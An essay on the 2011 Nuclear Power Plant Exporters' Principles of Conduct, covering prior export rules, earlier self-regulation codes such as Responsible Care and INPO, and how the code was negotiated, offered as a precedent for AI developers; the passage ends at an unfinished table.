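# The Nuclear Power Plant Exporters' Principles of Conduct: an industry code and its value as a precedent for AI developers

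## The rules on selling nuclear reactors abroad before 2008

The Nuclear Power Plant Exporters' Principles of Conduct (the Principles) are a voluntary code on the export of nuclear reactors. The main companies that sell reactors abroad, based in Canada, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the United States, announced it in September 2011, after three years of talks under the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank in Washington. The code covers safety, security, waste, compensation for accidents, the spread of nuclear weapons and business ethics. *World's leading nuclear power companies adopt principles of conduct* (Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, 2011) describes it as the industry's first voluntary export code of that breadth. The code is relevant outside nuclear power because commercial rivals under six governments agreed on rules for a dangerous technology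 though no law required it. The companies that train the most capable AI models would need to reach a similar agreement to have a code of conduct of their own.

Reactor exports were already heavily regulated when talks on the Principles began in 2008. What the Principles could add depended on which parts of a sale the existing rules covered and whom they bound.

### The parties and the stages of a sale

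The vendor is the company that designs the plant and sells it, and the vendor state is the country whose export laws bind the vendor. There were few vendors by 2008. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) is the intergovernmental body that issues nuclear safety standards and inspects nuclear material. Its 2008 report *International Status and Prospects of Nuclear Power* listed reactor suppliers in only eight countries: the six above, plus China and India. Areva was pairing up with Mitsubishi, General Electric with Hitachi, and Toshiba with Westinghouse.

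The customer is the company or agency that orders the plant. It is usually also the operator, the organisation that runs the plant. The customer state is the country where the plant will stand. Its government decides whether to have nuclear power and must set up a regulator to oversee safety and enforce the nuclear law. The regulator must be independent of the operator and of the officials promoting the nuclear programme.

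The IAEA's guide for newcomers, *Milestones in the Development of a National Infrastructure for Nuclear Power* (2007), divides the customer state's work into three phases. In the first, the government studies whether it wants nuclear power and what obligations that would bring. The guide advises it to talk to vendors during this phase, before making any commitment. In the second, the government builds up the regulator and the rest of the infrastructure until the country is ready to invite bids. The third covers bidding and construction, and ends when the plant is ready to operate. The three phases would take about 15 years in a country with little technical base and perhaps ten in a country with a strong one. The commitment lasts at least a century, since it includes dismantling the plant and disposing of the waste.

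For a vendor, the same process is a series of decisions as it markets a design, judges the buyer, negotiates and signs a contract, builds the plant, delivers fuel and hands over a plant that is ready to run. The *Nuclear Power Plant and Reactor Exporters' Principles of Conduct* (2015) attaches its conditions to these decisions. The site has no nuclear material to guard or account for until fuel arrives, and no spent fuel to store until the reactor runs. But a vendor is freest to walk away before it signs, which may be years before the customer state's laws and institutions are complete. A vendor judging the buyer at that stage therefore has to assess promises as well as what is already in place.

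Under the IAEA's safety principles, as the *Milestones* guide restates them, the operator has ultimate responsibility for safety, and the country's responsibility for the programme as a whole "cannot be subcontracted or avoided". The vendor formally has prime responsibility for neither, though it knows the design best.

### Rules against the spread of nuclear weapons

The export rules with the most force dealt with nuclear weapons. They stem from the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970. Member states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept safeguards, the IAEA's system of accounting and inspection, on all their nuclear material. Members may supply such states with nuclear material, or with equipment specially designed to process, use or produce it, only if safeguards apply to the material. A state may supplement its safeguards agreement with an Additional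 Protocol, which gives inspectors more information and wider access so that they can look for undeclared activities as well as check declared ones.

The treaty did not specify which equipment counted. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, formed by exporting governments after India's 1974 nuclear test, did so in guidelines first published in 1978. *Nuclear Export Controls* (Glasgow, Teplinsky and Markus, 2012) explains how they work. A "trigger list" names the items that call for special conditions, including reactors, reactor equipment, nuclear material and the associated technology. A government should allow the export of such an item only if the buyer will not use it for nuclear explosives, the item will have effective physical protection, and the recipient state has a safeguards agreement covering all its nuclear activities. The conditions did not include an Additional Protocol. If the buyer later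 passes the item on, the next recipient must give the same assurances. A second set of guidelines covers dual-use goods, which have both nuclear and ordinary industrial uses.

These guidelines are politically but not legally binding, and each government applies them through its own law. In 2008 the suppliers showed how much discretion this leaves them by lifting their restrictions on nuclear trade with India, the country whose nuclear test had led them to form the group. The IAEA expected the change to help India expand its nuclear power fifteenfold over two decades, UN News reported in *Interest in nuclear power continues to grow, UN reports* (2009).

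Besides the guidelines, two further layers of rules apply to nuclear exports. The first is bilateral cooperation agreements between the vendor state and the customer state. American law requires such an agreement (a "123 agreement", after a section of the Atomic Energy Act) before nuclear material can be exported, and most of these agreements require the recipient to get US consent before transferring American-supplied material or major equipment to another country. This also applies to spent fuel, so a country new to nuclear power that plans to ship its spent fuel abroad, because it cannot afford its own store, may need a foreign government's consent for its whole waste policy. Glasgow and colleagues found many similar consent rights in Japanese, South Korean and French agreements, while Russia kept to the lighter requirement in the suppliers' guidelines.

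The last layer is the national export licence, which, unlike the others, applied directly to companies. UN Security Council Resolution 1540 of 2004 required every UN member to control exports of weapons-related materials, to keep them from terrorists and other non-state actors. Governments ran these controls quite differently. In the United States, four agencies shared the work, and the nuclear regulator usually took a year or more to process a first reactor export. In Japan, one ministry handled everything. Glasgow and colleagues wrote for the Nuclear Energy Institute, the American industry's lobby, which wanted to show that American rules lost its members orders, so their account of the delays comes from an interested party. Their finding that all five countries they compared controlled substantially the same items does not depend on that complaint, and it shows that vendors faced a common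 minimum of restrictions on what they could ship, at least where weapons were the concern.

### Rules on safety, waste and security

The only binding treaty on safety was the 1994 Convention on Nuclear Safety. It requires member states, in general terms, to have such things as an independent regulator and emergency plans, and lets them decide how to meet these requirements. It has no enforcement mechanism. It also does not regulate exports, because it covers only what a state does about the plants on its own soil. States that have not joined have no duties under it.

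George Perkovich and Brian Radzinsky, who worked on the Principles at Carnegie, explain in the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Nuclear Law Bulletin No. 90* (2012) why the convention contains so little detail. After the Chernobyl accident of 1986, governments argued over whether a treaty should contain technical standards or only principles. A 1991 conference rejected a proposed compromise, an annex that states could update without reopening the treaty. The United States had argued that technical standards were unnecessary, might infringe on national sovereignty, could narrow the range of reactor designs, and might end up weaker than what strict regulators already required at home. Perkovich and Radzinsky think critics of the convention are a little unfair, since its drafters wanted many states to join quickly and relied on each state's own interest in avoiding accidents. They may be right,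 but a treaty built on self-interest gives a vendor or a neighbouring country little to point to when a state neglects its duties. The convention required states to separate their regulators effectively from the agencies promoting nuclear power. Japan, with decades of nuclear experience, had failed to do this, and the failure became a matter of wide concern only after the Fukushima accident in 2011.

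The IAEA's safety standards contain the detail that the convention lacks. A commission of senior national regulators develops them, so they represent what the people who license reactors agree on. But they are recommendations, and each country may choose whether to write them into its own rules.

A joint convention of 1997 likewise made each state responsible for its own spent fuel and radioactive waste. Another convention covered the physical protection of nuclear material. States agreed in 2005 to strengthen it, but several advanced nuclear countries, including the United States, had still not ratified the amendment in 2012. There were also treaties on liability for accidents. A customer state did not have to join any of these treaties.

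### What the rules left open

At the launch of the Principles, Carnegie's president, Jessica Mathews, said a code for companies was necessary because there were few binding international rules on nuclear exports apart from those against proliferation, and because existing agreements governed states and did not explicitly apply to private companies (Carnegie, *Announcing the Nuclear Power Plant Exporters' Principles of Conduct*, 2011). Perkovich and Radzinsky likewise found no single regime that covered the whole range of risks in exporting a civilian plant.

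All three worked for the organisation that had run the project, and had reason to exaggerate the gap, but the rules support their main point. Suppose that in 2008 a vendor had an offer from a state with a full safeguards agreement and sound physical protection, but with no working regulator, no plan for spent fuel and no law on compensating the victims of an accident. The suppliers' guidelines would not have prevented the sale. The Convention on Nuclear Safety would have obliged the buyer to fix some of these problems, but only if it had joined. The vendor had to rely on its own judgement and its government's in deciding whether to sign, and the international rules did not require that government to consider anything beyond proliferation.

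The IAEA had offered exporters only advice. Its *Milestones* guide says that decision makers in exporting countries, too, should ensure that a buyer has the infrastructure it needs, but the guide disclaims any intention of imposing standards. The agency's 2008 status report is weaker, saying that exporting governments and suppliers "may" have a role in understanding whether a country's infrastructure is adequate before they supply it. A vendor could check a buyer against the guide, which describes the conditions a country should have met by the time it invites bids and lists suppliers among the organisations that may use it to gain confidence in a country's infrastructure. But neither document obliged a vendor to make that check, or to turn down an order when the buyer fell short.

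How much this gap mattered depended on how many countries would be buying their first reactor. The customer state's regulator is supposed to check the vendor's work. No plant should run without its licence, and a vendor that cut corners would have to get them past its inspectors. This works well in a country with forty years of reactor operation, but poorly where the regulator is new and has never licensed a reactor, because the vendor will then know far more than the regulator.

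### How many new buyers

In mid-2008, 439 reactors were running in 30 countries, with a capacity of 372 gigawatts, and another 34 were under construction. The IAEA projected that capacity would reach between 473 and 748 gigawatts by 2030. Seven years earlier, its low projection had still shown a decline. Demand for electricity was growing, fossil fuel prices were high and volatile, and governments wanted to cut carbon emissions.

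The IAEA counted 51 countries without nuclear power that had shown an interest in it. Iran was already building its first plant, and 12 others were actively preparing. Mohamed ElBaradei, then the agency's director general, named Turkey, Egypt, Vietnam and Nigeria among the 12 in a speech that October, according to Electricity Forum's *IAEA advises caution as new wave of nuclear projects takes off*. By 2010 the IAEA counted about 60 countries that were interested in, considering or planning nuclear power.

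The agency's own figures, however, gave grounds to doubt that this interest would lead to many new plants. Only one of the 12 countries in active preparation had got as far as preparing an invitation to bid, and most of the others had made no final decision. A common rule of thumb is that a single generating unit should make up no more than a tenth of a grid's capacity, and by that rule 20 of the interested countries had grids too small for any reactor then on the market. The agency expected about five to 20 countries to have a first plant running by 2030, and most of the growth to come from countries that already had reactors. *IAEA: Nuclear capacity could double by 2030* (World Nuclear News, 2008) reported that even the low projection assumed that everything under construction or in the pipeline would be built, so it was not a worst case.

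Other forecasts were much higher. The OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency, which serves mostly industrialised countries, suggested in 2008 that the world could be building 54 reactors a year in the coming decades. An analysis from the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center described that pace as unlikely but treated the spread to new countries as a serious possibility. More than two dozen states, half of them developing countries, had plans, and the number of states with reactors could double if all of them followed through. Sharon Squassoni of Carnegie, in *Nuclear Renaissance* (2008), expected nuclear power's share of the world's electricity to fall unless governments invested heavily and changed their policies.

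Even the lower figures were worrying for the export rules, because five new nuclear countries would mean five regulators learning their job on a first reactor. The vendors competing for those orders had also been through decades of few sales, in which many of their rivals left the business. Perkovich and Radzinsky argue that in such a market, a vendor that suspects its competitors of cutting corners to win contracts has reason to relax its own standards. They wrote this in 2012, after the financial crisis and Fukushima had made orders even scarcer, and they present it as something that could happen. A company acting alone could do little about it, because a buyer that disliked its conditions could go to another vendor, and the rules common to all vendors covered only proliferation.

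Early in 2009, Squassoni (2009) called for stronger rules on nuclear commerce as one way to limit the risks of any expansion of nuclear power. Her colleagues had already raised the matter with reactor vendors at a first meeting in October 2008.

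## Earlier voluntary codes in nuclear power and other industries

By 2008, chemical manufacturers, banks, clothing brands and the utilities that run America's nuclear plants had all agreed on rules that no law required them to follow, a practice known as industry self-regulation. Some of these codes had much more effect than others, and the reasons are relevant to what reactor vendors could expect from a code of their own.

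### Why firms make promises and break them

Industries usually adopt codes when their firms share a bad reputation, or are "tarred by the same brush", as King and Lenox put it in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). Nash compared the environmental codes of American trade associations and found them only in industries that citizens and government thought unsafe, untrustworthy or lacking in self-control. The chemical industry is the standard example. In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The share of the public with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30 to 14 per cent between 1980 and 1990, and most people did not distinguish one chemical company from another.

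A second motive is fear of regulation, which a few bad performers can bring on a whole industry. A third, familiar to reactor vendors, is fear of being undercut by less careful rivals. A common code offers some assurance that those rivals will show similar restraint. *NuPoC as Corporate Responsibility*, a text explaining the Principles, emphasizes reputation and the business risks of disappointing society, and argues that companies "do well by doing the right thing".

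Codes can be hard to keep because an industry's good reputation also benefits firms that did nothing to earn it. Economists call this free riding, and it takes two forms. Bad performers may join a code to hide among the good ones (adverse selection), and any member may sign the code and then skip the expensive parts (moral hazard). Both depend on outsiders being unable to tell the members apart.

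The problem comes down to a simple condition. A firm that cares only about profit keeps a costly promise when

gain from breaking it < chance of detection × loss if detected.

Suppose vendors A and B are bidding for one reactor in a country without a working nuclear regulator, and both have promised not to sign until there is one. The contract would bring $500 million in profit (all figures here are invented). If both vendors keep their promise, each has an even chance of winning and an expected profit of $250 million. If only A offers to sign at once, the buyer picks A, whose expected profit rises to $500 million. A therefore gains $250 million by breaking its promise. A sees a 20 per cent chance that others will find out, which would cost it $400 million in lost orders and more expensive financing. The expected loss is only $80 million, so A breaks its promise.

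| A's expected result, in millions of dollars (invented) | B keeps the promise | B breaks the promise |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps the promise | 250 | 0 |
| A breaks the promise | 420 | 170 |

A does better by $170 million if it breaks the promise, whatever it expects B to do, and the same is true of B. Both therefore offer to sign early and end up with $170 million each, when they could have had $250 million each by keeping the promise. Better detection alone would not change this. With a 50 per cent chance of discovery, the expected loss is $200 million, which is still less than the gain. If discovery also cost $600 million, the expected loss would be $300 million and both would wait for the regulator.

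Fear of an accident may not be enough to stop A from selling too early. Suppose an early sale to this buyer adds a one per cent chance of a disaster that would cost each vendor $10 billion in lost business. This adds $100 million to A's expected loss, bringing it to $180 million at the original odds of detection, which is still too small to deter A. The added risk also restrains A only if A believes that B will hold back. If B will make the early sale anyway, A faces the risk of an accident whether or not it bids honestly.

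Companies cannot confidently quantify these things, and some people in them keep promises because they think they should. Still, the condition draws attention to what a firm would gain by cheating, who would notice, and what the firm would then lose.

### Responsible Care, a code without penalties

Some scholars think penalties matter less than economists claim. They argue that a code can work by embarrassing laggards in front of their peers, by changing what managers regard as normal, and by spreading good methods that pay for themselves. King and Lenox used Responsible Care, the programme the American chemical manufacturers' association adopted in 1989, to test this view against the economists'.

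Responsible Care had over 100 management practices, which the association required all its members to adopt. But the practices specified what a firm should do, not what it should achieve. A company could satisfy the requirement to keep reducing waste by redesigning its production or by using less paper in its offices. Each firm assessed its own progress once a year and submitted the result, signed by its chief executive. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a member for persistent violations but had never done so.

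American factories must report their toxic releases to the government, so King and Lenox could compare members with non-members. They studied 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996, weighted each chemical by its toxicity, and compared each plant's releases with those expected for its size and industry. Firms that joined were on average larger, better known and dirtier than the rest. After joining, they improved no faster than non-members, and by some measures more slowly.

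The finding that members improved more slowly is less certain. It lost statistical significance once the researchers controlled for lasting differences between firms, and members may have reported their emissions more carefully. Toxic emissions from the industry as a whole fell by nearly half in the same period, and the code may have contributed to that by raising expectations for all companies. The study does undermine the claim that membership identified the better companies. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill, the US inquiry into the 2010 blowout in the Gulf of Mexico, later cited analysis attributing the programme's success to peer pressure among executives, but there is little sign of that success in the emissions data for the 1990s.

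### How the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations works

American reactor operators had by then built a much stricter system. In 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The presidential commission that investigated called for strict government standards and said the industry must also "set and police its own standards of excellence". Two months later, in December, the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO).

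INPO has no legal power over its members. GAO's *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991) explains that INPO's board consists mainly of its members' chief executives and that its standards aim above the legal minimum. INPO knows the plants well because it inspects them regularly. The National Commission, which studied INPO as a possible model for offshore drilling, described how the inspections worked around 2010. About 20 people examined each of the country's 66 nuclear sites every two years. A third of them were permanent inspectors, a third were on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months, and the rest came from other utilities for that one inspection. They spent two weeks studying the plant's data, two weeks on the site, and another week or two writing up and reviewing the results. INPO matched the industry's salaries, so it could hire people who knew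 as much as those they were inspecting.

INPO grades each site from 1, the best, to 5. Once a year its president takes the chief executives, 26 at the time, into a private room and tells them every site's grade. An executive whose plant has a 4 must explain it on the spot. A 5 triggers a shutdown, though INPO had not given one since the late 1980s. About 40 per cent of sites had a 1, and only those were announced at the dinner for all the conference's guests. One former head of a utility's nuclear operations compared a 1 to an Academy Award.

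Low grades also cost utilities money, because Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual company that insures them against damage to their own plants, charges lower premiums to sites with top grades. It requires owners to belong to INPO or show that they have equivalent oversight. No member had ever left INPO to rely on equivalent oversight instead.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that can close a plant, backs both. Peach Bottom, a plant owned by Philadelphia Electric, showed how much that power mattered. From December 1984 INPO's inspectors reported serious problems, including workers asleep on the job. INPO sent letters, scheduled more inspections and met the company's managers, but the company's response did not satisfy it. Its concerns then prompted the NRC to order a shutdown. When the company submitted a plan for restarting, a panel convened by INPO condemned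 it, and in 1988 several top executives lost their jobs. Peer pressure had failed at Peach Bottom for years, and INPO needed a government order to gain the reputation for power it has had since.

INPO made cheating likely to be detected and the resulting loss large. Utilities also had little to gain from cheating. King and Lenox point out that government regulation limited economic competition among them, so a careless operator could not expect to take its neighbour's customers. Reactor vendors, by contrast, compete for every order, so they may have more to gain from cheating.

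### The evidence on INPO's results

The fullest study is *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), by the political scientist Joseph Rees, which draws on well over a hundred interviews. It describes the appalling state of safety practice before the accident and presents INPO as a powerful force in changing it. The title refers to the executives' sense that an accident at any one plant would ruin them all. Rees calls the system communitarian regulation and judges it a surprising success. But he did not attribute that success to fellow feeling alone. In a later article, which King and Lenox quote, he called the NRC the "regulatory gorilla in the closet".

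The National Commission reported that in INPO's first 30 years, plants became more efficient and had far fewer automatic emergency shutdowns. The energy reporter Camacho (2026) writes in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* that a 1998 MIT study, which modelled INPO's effect on the country's reactors, also found fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full output.

It is hard to establish how much of this INPO caused, and nobody has done so. The National Commission gave it credit only "in part". Every American utility with a nuclear plant belongs to INPO, so unlike in the chemical industry, there are no non-members to compare with members. The NRC was also reforming its own work after Three Mile Island, and the utilities were learning from experience and could save money by avoiding shutdowns. INPO probably helped a good deal, since its methods fit the problem closely.

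Secrecy makes independent judgement even harder. INPO does not publish its evaluations, arguing that utilities would become defensive and aim to meet requirements instead of seeking excellence. That is plausible, but the GAO found about 12 cases in two years in which the NRC had dropped its own safety notice because INPO had already warned the industry. The operators knew of the hazard in these cases, but the public might not have. In 1993 the campaign group Public Citizen compared confidential INPO reports with the NRC's public ones, and the Los Angeles Times' *Study Faults NRC on Problems at Nuclear Plants* reported that INPO had found a range of problems that the NRC had apparently neither investigated nor made public.

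A regulator may also come to rely on the industry's own inspectors. In 1982 the NRC cut one kind of special inspection from ten a year to between three and six because INPO was doing similar work, though in 1991 the GAO found no sign that the NRC was using INPO's evaluations in place of its own inspections. More recently, the NRC's chair, Ho Nieh, told Camacho that INPO's process was "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does", and he has defended plans for fewer government inspections by pointing to the industry's strong safety culture. Yet of nine companies in a federal pilot programme for new reactors, only one had joined INPO's programme for suppliers by April 2026. An adviser to one of the others said it was too early to commit. Such newcomers would benefit from the public trust that INPO's members have built, and a single accident could damage that trust for everyone.

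The National Commission concluded from INPO's history that self-policing can supplement government regulation but cannot replace it. As a counterexample, it cited a voluntary programme, begun in 2004, in which the US Securities and Exchange Commission let large investment banks assess their own risks. The agency's chairman ended the programme four years later, after the failures of the financial crisis, and called it "fundamentally flawed".

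### The World Association of Nuclear Operators

Operators worldwide drew the same lesson from the Chernobyl accident of 1986 that Americans had drawn from Three Mile Island, and in 1989 they founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO). INPO's *our history* describes leaders who set aside competitive and regional differences to assess and compare their plants, help each other and exchange information.

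WANO could copy INPO's peer reviews of plants, but not the authority behind them. Its members answer to many national regulators, some much weaker than the NRC, and no regulator can close a plant in another country. An operator that ignored its peers' advice therefore had less to fear than Philadelphia Electric did, unless its own government intervened.

Reactor vendors' position was closer to WANO's than to INPO's, since they too worked under several governments. They also had no international association to start from. According to Perkovich and Radzinsky's article for the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency, this lack made operators much more prominent internationally than vendors.

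### Four codes that resemble the Principles

Perkovich and Radzinsky compare the Principles with several codes from outside the nuclear industry and one from within it. The table shows where four of these codes came from and how each is checked.

| Code | Whom it covers | Who started it | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equator Principles | Banks that finance large projects | The International Finance Corporation, part of the World Bank Group, led the work | Each bank reviews and reports on its own lending |
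| Voluntary Principles on Security and Human Rights | Mainly oil, gas and mining companies that use guards or soldiers to protect their sites | The US State Department and the British Foreign Office | Participants report to one another |
| Fair Labor Association | Clothing brands and other manufacturers | The Clinton administration prompted it | Independent outside monitors |
| World Nuclear Association's Charter of Ethics | Companies in the nuclear industry | The World Nuclear Association, a trade body | Members themselves; the association has no inspectors |

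Only the Fair Labor Association routinely sends in outsiders. Perkovich and Radzinsky say that unpublished self-assessment is the least risky kind of monitoring for a company and the least credible. The vendors nevertheless began with something close to it, assessing themselves and discussing the results in closed meetings.

Governments or an intergovernmental body helped start three of the four codes, whereas the nuclear vendors drafted the Principles without direct government participation. Perkovich and Radzinsky list this among the Principles' distinctive features. It is not clear that this was an advantage, because a government that has helped launch a code has some stake in its success, and companies may suspect that the government will legislate if the code fails.

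The charter, like Responsible Care, has a different weakness. A trade association that writes rules for its members usually also lobbies for them. Oil industry representatives told the National Commission that safety standards from the American Petroleum Institute, which also lobbied for the industry, had sunk towards a "lowest common denominator" that almost any operator could meet. King and Lenox add that such a body can protect its members by influencing how the public perceives a problem without fixing it.

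They also doubt that competitors can police each other, because antitrust law often limits how far firms may punish one another for breaking a collective agreement. They propose that checks and penalties be left to "informed outsiders", who could be regulators, independent certifiers or campaign groups with access to good data. King later repeated the point in the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, observing that the more successful programmes often use third parties to check compliance and draw on pressure from campaigners or the threat of regulation. Carnegie was an outsider to the reactor business and could recruit people who knew it well, but it had no power to inspect or penalise vendors.

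## How the Principles were negotiated, 2008 to 2011

Carnegie first brought reactor vendors and outside experts together in October 2008 and launched the Principles on 15 September 2011. Most public information about the talks comes from the people who ran them, above all Perkovich and Radzinsky's article for the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency. Perkovich directed Carnegie's nuclear policy programme. He and his colleague Ariel Levite, a senior official at the Israeli Atomic Energy Commission until 2007, presented the Principles at the launch and explained them to reporters.

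### The drafting meetings

Carnegie recruited the experts first, and they met with a handful of interested vendors to discuss whether a code was desirable and what it might contain. Carnegie then used its contacts and foreign offices to persuade every company it knew to be exporting reactors, or preparing to export them, to send a representative. The experts led discussions of existing standards and used the results to write a first draft. At each meeting, the companies' representatives argued over the draft and left with a revised version, which became the starting point for the next meeting. Between meetings, Carnegie's staff and the experts spoke to each company separately to hear its objections and look for ways to resolve them.

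Accounts differ on how many meetings the negotiations took. *原子力発電所輸出者の為の行動原則* (2013), a summary by Hitachi-GE, Toshiba and Mitsubishi Heavy Industries for Japan's Atomic Energy Commission, counts eight. The project's own account, republished by the Japan Atomic Industrial Forum (JAIF), a trade body, as *History* (2020), lists seven: Brussels, Tokyo, Washington, Paris, Toronto, Seoul and Brussels again. The Japanese companies may have included a separate meeting held in the summer of 2011 on the Fukushima accident. Perkovich and Radzinsky write that the group met roughly every three months, but they also call the Seoul meeting of October 2010 the sixth. If the first was in October 2008, the average gap was nearly five months.

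Where possible, the companies sent their general counsel or chief nuclear engineer, who could understand the experts' drafts. Carnegie found that those who had argued over the text came to feel responsible for it and explained it to their colleagues. Some representatives already knew corporate codes well, while others thought such codes did not matter. Even with interpreters, discussing the wording could be tedious. The participants settled on the title "Principles of Conduct" because "code" means a legal agreement in some of their languages.

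By the end of the Seoul meeting, the participants had agreed on most of the text, and most of the companies had informally promised to adopt it. The companies began their final internal reviews, hoping to finish by the end of 2010, and Carnegie prepared to announce the Principles the following spring.

### Why a think tank convened the talks

Carnegie sold no reactors and took no position for or against nuclear power. According to Carnegie's summary of the launch, its president, Jessica Mathews, said there that this independence assured the companies that the project was not an attempt to undermine other countries' nuclear industries. A Russian or South Korean vendor had some reason to worry about that, since Carnegie was based in Washington and the vendor competed with American companies. Perkovich and Radzinsky say Carnegie needed time to convince the participants that it was impartial.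 It also kept the talks confidential so that companies could speak frankly without outsiders misinterpreting them.

Carnegie paid for the project with its own funds and grants from the Hewlett and Sloan foundations. World Nuclear News' *Reactor vendors sign up to code* reported that no government or industry funding went into the negotiations, apart from what the vendors spent on their own participation. But according to JAIF's history, the project did receive expertise and services from Bruce Power, a Canadian company that runs nuclear plants and was not one of the vendors.

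### Why experts wrote the draft

The table shows the main experts who worked on the draft and what each contributed.

| Expert | Background | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Richard Meserve | Former chairman of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission | Oversaw the principle on safety |
| Jukka Laaksonen | Head of STUK, the Finnish nuclear regulator | Oversaw the principle on safety |
| Frank Saunders | Vice president at Bruce Power | Oversaw the principle on physical security |
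| Jacques Bouchard | Adviser to the chairman of France's atomic energy commission | Oversaw the principle on the environment and spent fuel |
| Omer Brown | American lawyer | Advised on liability for nuclear accidents |
| Nathalie Horbach | Consultant on nuclear law at Dundee University | Advised on liability for nuclear accidents |
| Pierre Goldschmidt | Former head of safeguards at the IAEA | Advised during the drafting |
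| Gare Smith | Partner at the law firm Foley Hoag and former State Department official | Advised on corporate responsibility and antitrust law |

Perkovich and Radzinsky say the companies took the project seriously because of the experts' standing. They also credit the experts with making the Principles more detailed than the usual industry statement. Carnegie wanted a text that sceptical outsiders would find credible, so it had to specify what a vendor should do at each stage of a sale.

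The experts wrote the draft, but the companies decided how demanding the Principles would be. The first adopters agreed to the text by consensus, according to Carnegie's *Nuclear Power Plant Exporters' Principles of Conduct*, and any company could refuse to sign. The experts therefore looked for wording that every company could accept, even when they did not think it ideal. But Carnegie also repeatedly told the companies that the project would lose credibility without certain standards. The experts still decided what the companies would argue about, and probably got more detail into the text than the companies would have volunteered.

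### Why governments stayed out

Perkovich and Radzinsky give two reasons for keeping governments out of the drafting. Governments had long resisted international initiatives that seemed to infringe on their right to regulate nuclear energy at home, so Carnegie and the vendors thought the project was more likely to succeed without government involvement. Governments and companies were also wary of a project that might look like an attempt to replace regulation with something less strict.

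The separation from governments was only partial. Carnegie kept the vendors' governments informed at every step, which gave them opportunities to object. Areva, Atomstroyexport and the China National Nuclear Corporation (CNNC) were state-controlled. Laaksonen still headed the Finnish regulator while he worked on the safety principle, though Finland exported no reactors. The United Arab Emirates' ambassador to the IAEA attended at least one drafting meeting, according to the guest list that Hitachi-GE, Toshiba and Mitsubishi Heavy Industries gave the Japanese commission. His country was then starting its first nuclear power programme. The organisers did avoid a negotiation between governments, in which each delegation would have had to defend its national law.

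### The antitrust precaution

Competitors who meet to discuss how they will sell their products can easily break antitrust law, which restricts agreements to fix prices, divide up customers or jointly refuse to deal with someone. The group therefore adopted guidelines that let the companies discuss matters of broad public interest but not exchange commercially sensitive information. Lawyers from Foley Hoag attended every meeting of the vendors to make sure they complied. The firm's corporate social responsibility practice also helped Carnegie run the project.

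Antitrust law may also explain why the Principles leave each vendor to judge for itself whether a customer state meets the conditions, and why Carnegie's announcement stressed that each company had "independently" undertaken to apply them. If the vendors had decided together which countries were ready for a reactor, a rejected buyer could have accused them of a boycott.

This arrangement made it harder for the vendors to check on one another. A vendor is most tempted to break the Principles during a bid, and the lawyers were there to keep information such as bid terms out of the discussion. The vendors could explain how they applied the Principles in general but could not safely compare what each was offering the same buyer.

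### What the vendors wanted

Manufacturers told the Japanese press that the Principles were "beneficial to sales" because they would reassure governments and companies planning to buy reactors, according to Eco-Business' *Nuclear plant manufacturers developed Principles of Conduct*. The manufacturers also wanted more influence in international discussions of nuclear power.

Competition was another reason for the companies to agree on a code. New vendors, some with little experience, were entering the market, and established companies would benefit if the newcomers had to follow the same rules. JAIF's *About NuPoC* (2020), which reproduces the project's description of itself, lists free and fair competition as one of the aims. Perkovich said at the launch that the companies had "established a norm" that new entrants would be expected to follow (AFP, *Nuclear plant firms adopt landmark code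 of conduct*, 2011).

At the same time, the vendors did not want conditions that would drive away customers. Perkovich told AFP that they had been careful to avoid a document that many countries could not comply with, and that this was one reason the text went back and forth so much. Levite said the Principles were "not a denial regime" and were not meant to exclude anyone.

The Principles expect a customer state to belong to the Convention on Nuclear Safety, but a vendor may also accept a state that intends to join before its reactor starts running. An intention to join is therefore enough when the contract is signed, although AFP reported that the membership condition would rule out Iran and North Korea. In *主要原子炉メーカーによる行動規範の採択*, an analysis written soon after the launch, the Japan Atomic Energy Agency (JAEA), a state research body, suggested that the Principles left out a requirement for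 full safeguards because it would have blocked sales to India.

Strict conditions would do more to reassure the public and restrain careless competitors, but they would leave the vendors with fewer countries to sell to. The vendors could set high standards without immediately turning buyers away by accepting promises of reform as well as completed reforms. How strict the Principles are in practice therefore depends on how sceptically a vendor treats those promises.

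### The effect of the Fukushima accident

On 11 March 2011, two weeks before Carnegie was due to announce the Principles, an earthquake and tsunami crippled the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan. Perkovich and Radzinsky write that the organisers postponed the launch because the public might have seen the Principles as a hasty attempt by the industry to repair its image. Eco-Business gives a different reason, that the companies needed time to add safety provisions. Both reasons probably contributed, but the first explains why Carnegie postponed an announcement that was otherwise ready.

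Areva's *Nuclear Power Plant Exporters' Principles of Conduct* (2013), a copy prepared for its suppliers, dates the first final version to 20 May 2011 in Brussels. Perkovich and Radzinsky describe a meeting that summer to consider whether the Fukushima accident called for changes. The companies added wording on designing and building plants so that operators could prepare properly for emergencies. They also updated the references to IAEA documents, including a newly revised safety standard on reactor design, and heard from the World Association of Nuclear Operators about how vendors and operators could cooperate. Areva's copy lists no new version until December, so the companies probably made the summer changes without redating the text.

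The accident seems to have changed the Principles only slightly. None of the revisions that Perkovich and Radzinsky describe altered what a vendor must find out about a customer state before signing a contract. The drafts were confidential, however, so outsiders have to rely on the organisers' account of what changed. The companies had only a few months to learn from the accident, which investigators were still studying, and they promised to revise the text again as more became known.

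Fukushima showed how much the vendors depended on one another's reputations. The accident contributed to Germany's decision to abandon nuclear power and to debates in France and Japan over using less of it. Perkovich and Radzinsky thought another severe accident, especially a deadlier one, could reduce nuclear power to a rarely used source of energy. The vendors had agreed on most of the text before Fukushima gave them this reason to want it.

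### Who adopted the Principles and who did not

Carnegie's announcement said that nine companies had adopted the Principles, but it listed ten. Carnegie's summary of the launch event said that eleven companies had taken part in the talks. The table reconciles these numbers.

| Company | Country | In the talks | On the launch list |
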